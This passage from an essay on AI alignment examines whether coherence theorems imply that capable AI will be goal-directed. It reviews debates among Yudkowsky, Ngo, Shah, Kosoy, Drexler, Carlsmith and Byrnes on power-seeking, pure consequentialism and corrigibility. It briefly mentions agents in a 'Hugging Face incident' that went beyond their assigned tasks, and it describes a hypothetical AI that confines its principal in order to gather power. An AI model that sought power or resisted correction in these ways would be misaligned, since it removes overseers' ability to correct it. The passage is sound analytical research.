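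Shah's objection defeats the first reading by removing the step that leads to goals, but it doesn't affect the second reading, which doesn't rely on that step. Thornley's objection applies to both. The city planner can work skillfully for wildlife and for children although no utility function fits her preferences. So even on the second reading, the theorems don't show that every capable agent with goals must maximize expected utility.

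Kosoy's reason for expecting goal-directed AI depends little on that claim. In the same review, Kosoy says knowing that goal-directed agents maximize expected utility "doesn't buy us much", and that the VNM theorem's assumptions aren't good enough for studying such agents. Kosoy expects goal-directed AI because people will need it to protect the world from dangerous AI systems. Kosoy argues that this would take sophisticated long-term plans, and that the ability to produce such plans is almost by definition goal-directedness.

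### What utility theory predicted

In 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for impressive predictions that his theory had made in advance. A discussion log from that year, mainly between Shah and Yudkowsky, reproduces part of the exchange.

Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was treating probability theory like Newton's theory of gravity, which was a theory about the world that could have been false, and which people had used to predict the existence of Neptune. He compared it instead to Newton's calculus, as a tool for organizing what we know. It would have been a mistake to ask Newton for a valuable object that calculus had produced. The sensible question was how he knew that his calculus fitted the movements of the planets. Yudkowsky thought Ngo should likewise ask how we know that something in the world will be close to the abstraction.

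Ngo replied that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense. By then the debate was about "consequentialism", Yudkowsky's term for something like choosing actions for their results. Ngo couldn't tell whether the concept was precise enough to predict anything. He said he would be in much the same position if the investor George Soros told him that reflexivity, Soros's theory of markets, predicted something. Ngo would have preferred a full explanation of consequentialism, but he thought successful predictions would at least show that it was more than a suggestive metaphor.

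Yudkowsky's answer is a reasonable defense of probability theory, but it fits the second reading of his work much better than the first. If utility theory is a tool like calculus, it can't show that an AI will have goals, just as calculus can't show that planets exist.

Another participant in the debate thought that coherence and consequentialism were different properties. A system with plenty of resources can waste many of them and still achieve its goal. A rich traveler could drive around Omohundro's loop of cities all week and still be in Berkeley by Sunday. A powerful AI might also achieve its goals despite a lot of waste, so its incoherence wouldn't show that it is safe.

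### Plans that require looking ahead

The same log contains an argument for goal-directed AI that doesn't mention coherence. Shah had summarized Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Ngo and asked him to check it. In outline:

1. Developers will keep improving AI until it can produce plans that change the world.
2. The simplest way to produce such plans is to forecast what might happen, consider the consequences, and search for ways around obstacles. A long list of shallow rules is unlikely to be enough.
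3. Developers select systems that do impressive things, so they will eventually get systems that reason in this way. But that selection doesn't determine what the plans aim at, and most goals make survival and power useful.

Yudkowsky corrected several phrases, including Shah's description of this as his "main argument", because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions. But he didn't correct the second step, which gives a reason to expect goal-directed AI, as people had thought the theorems would. According to that step, AI will reason about results because hard problems require it, not because any other way of choosing would be incoherent. The step doesn't depend on the coherence argument, since an agent can look ahead and search for ways around obstacles even if it has preferential gaps.

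The argument is open to other objections. Ngo suggested building an AI that states plans but doesn't carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this would help only a little, because the plan itself is dangerous. If it has the wrong aim and nobody understands it, the people who carry it out could cause the catastrophe. Shah agreed that this kind of planning was a major danger. But he said people would notice where a plan led unless it was complicated, so separating planning from action might be enough until AI became much more intelligent.

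In an earlier discussion with Kosoy, Shah gave Google Maps as an example of a planner that doesn't seek power. It finds a good route for the driver to follow and never tries to take control of the roads. Kosoy answered that Google Maps plans only within a model that people gave it. A generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world, and a good enough model would imply that resources and survival are useful.

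However, a system can predict that something would be useful without pursuing it. Google Maps with more data might predict that bribing a mayor would clear a road, but it would still return only routes, just as the chess program searches only over moves. The planning argument is therefore stronger for systems that can consider any action than for systems that choose from a fixed set of options.

### What people will buy and what training rewards

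Developers could build only planners with a fixed menu. In the post that followed his 2018 objection, Shah considered an economic reason to think they won't. People want machines to help them achieve their goals, so a machine that pursues goals on their behalf is valuable. This argument relies on demand for such machines, not on a theorem. Shah took it more seriously than the coherence argument, but he thought people might get similar benefits from other designs, such as systems that imitate people.

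In 2019, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each doing a limited job such as translating a document or designing a chip. Together, he argued, they could match the abilities of a superintelligent agent without having long-term goals. This is a reply to the economic argument, since customers who want a document translated don't need an agent with other goals. Companies have built agents anyway, and those in the Hugging Face incident went beyond the limited tasks they were given.

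The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI also relies on incentives. Bales cites it as a source on the dangers of advanced AI, but not as an inspiration for the coherence argument. Carlsmith is concerned with highly capable systems that make plans, act on them and understand what they could gain from power over people. He expects these systems to be useful enough that developers will have strong reasons to build them. This forecast doesn't depend on the coherence argument, but it would be much weaker if customers turned out to prefer Drexler's services.

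In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from what training selects for. Developers reward AI systems for succeeding at difficult tasks, and systems that keep going when they meet an obstacle succeed more often. Training therefore favors systems that behave as if they want to succeed, even if nobody intended to produce them.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the effect of training depends on where a system gets its abilities. Language models first learn to predict human-written text and only later learn from rewards. In an example he describes as somewhat made up, a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a difficult mathematical proof after learning from text. The chance rises to 1% after training on feedback about its answers, and to 30% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Rewards made success 300 times as likely, but if the untrained model's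 chance was 1 in 10⁵⁰, learning from text had already made it 10⁴⁷ times as likely.

Byrnes concludes that the language models of 2025 mostly did what people would do in similar circumstances, which is why they usually seemed nice. He expects future systems that get their abilities from rewards to pursue their goals ruthlessly, unless researchers find a way to prevent it. He also warns that language models could become more like those systems as companies use more reinforcement learning. His argument doesn't depend on the systems being coherent, though it would fail if reinforcement learning produced systems that cared about people.

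### Whether goals crowd out everything else

Byrnes calls a preference consequentialist if it concerns the state of the world after a course of action, especially long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. He expects superintelligent AI to have some consequentialist preferences, because the best way to accomplish something ambitious is to want it accomplished. But he thinks it could have other kinds too.

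Byrnes says that Yudkowsky seems to expect purely consequentialist AI by default, and that Yudkowsky's argument for utility maximization assumes the purely consequentialist preferences it is meant to support. After a commenter accused Byrnes of misreading Yudkowsky, he added a note saying that he might have. He then considered three possible arguments for expecting pure consequentialism.

The first is that purely consequentialist AI systems would outcompete the others. Byrnes replies that a single AI could prevent any rivals from appearing without being a pure consequentialist. John von Neumann, like everyone, cared about more than distant outcomes, but an AI comparable to a million sped-up copies of him would be powerful enough to do this.

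The second argument, which also came up in response to Shah's post, is that an AI's consequentialist preferences would override its other preferences. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least overstated, because it assumes the AI would treat those other preferences as rules to follow reluctantly while looking for loopholes. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their intelligence to be a better friend, not to find loopholes in friendship.

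The commenter defended a version of this argument about AIs that build successors. An AI that wants more people to live will make sure its successor wants the same, but an AI that merely refuses to commit murder itself has no such reason to pass on its refusal. Similarly, someone who hates picking up insects may be happy to build a robot that does it.

Byrnes answered that some preferences about what happens along the way would also survive. An AI that wants him to end up with power might lock him up somewhere safe, gather as much power as it can, and hand it to him later. If it instead wants him to keep power throughout, it would presumably let him correct it and would have a reason to build successors that also let him correct them. The commenter agreed that such a goal would last but still called it consequentialist.

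The third argument is that training selects the systems that earn the most reward, which in the limit are those that single-mindedly pursue it. Byrnes thinks this is a real danger in the kind of AI he expects. But he thinks people acquire compassion and respect for norms from a kind of reward that doesn't depend only on outward behavior. If so, developers might be able to give an AI a similar reward function, although nobody yet knows how to write one.

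The coherence argument matters most for the debate over corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. Byrnes suspects that Yudkowsky considers corrigibility unnatural for an advanced AI because he assumes pure consequentialism. If the theorems showed that every capable agent had complete preferences and cared only about outcomes, developers would have little reason to try Thornley's proposal or to reward an AI for how it acts. Since the theorems don't show this, anyone who predicts that an AI will lose its willingness to be corrected needs another argument. Byrnes considers three and finds only the one about training alarming.
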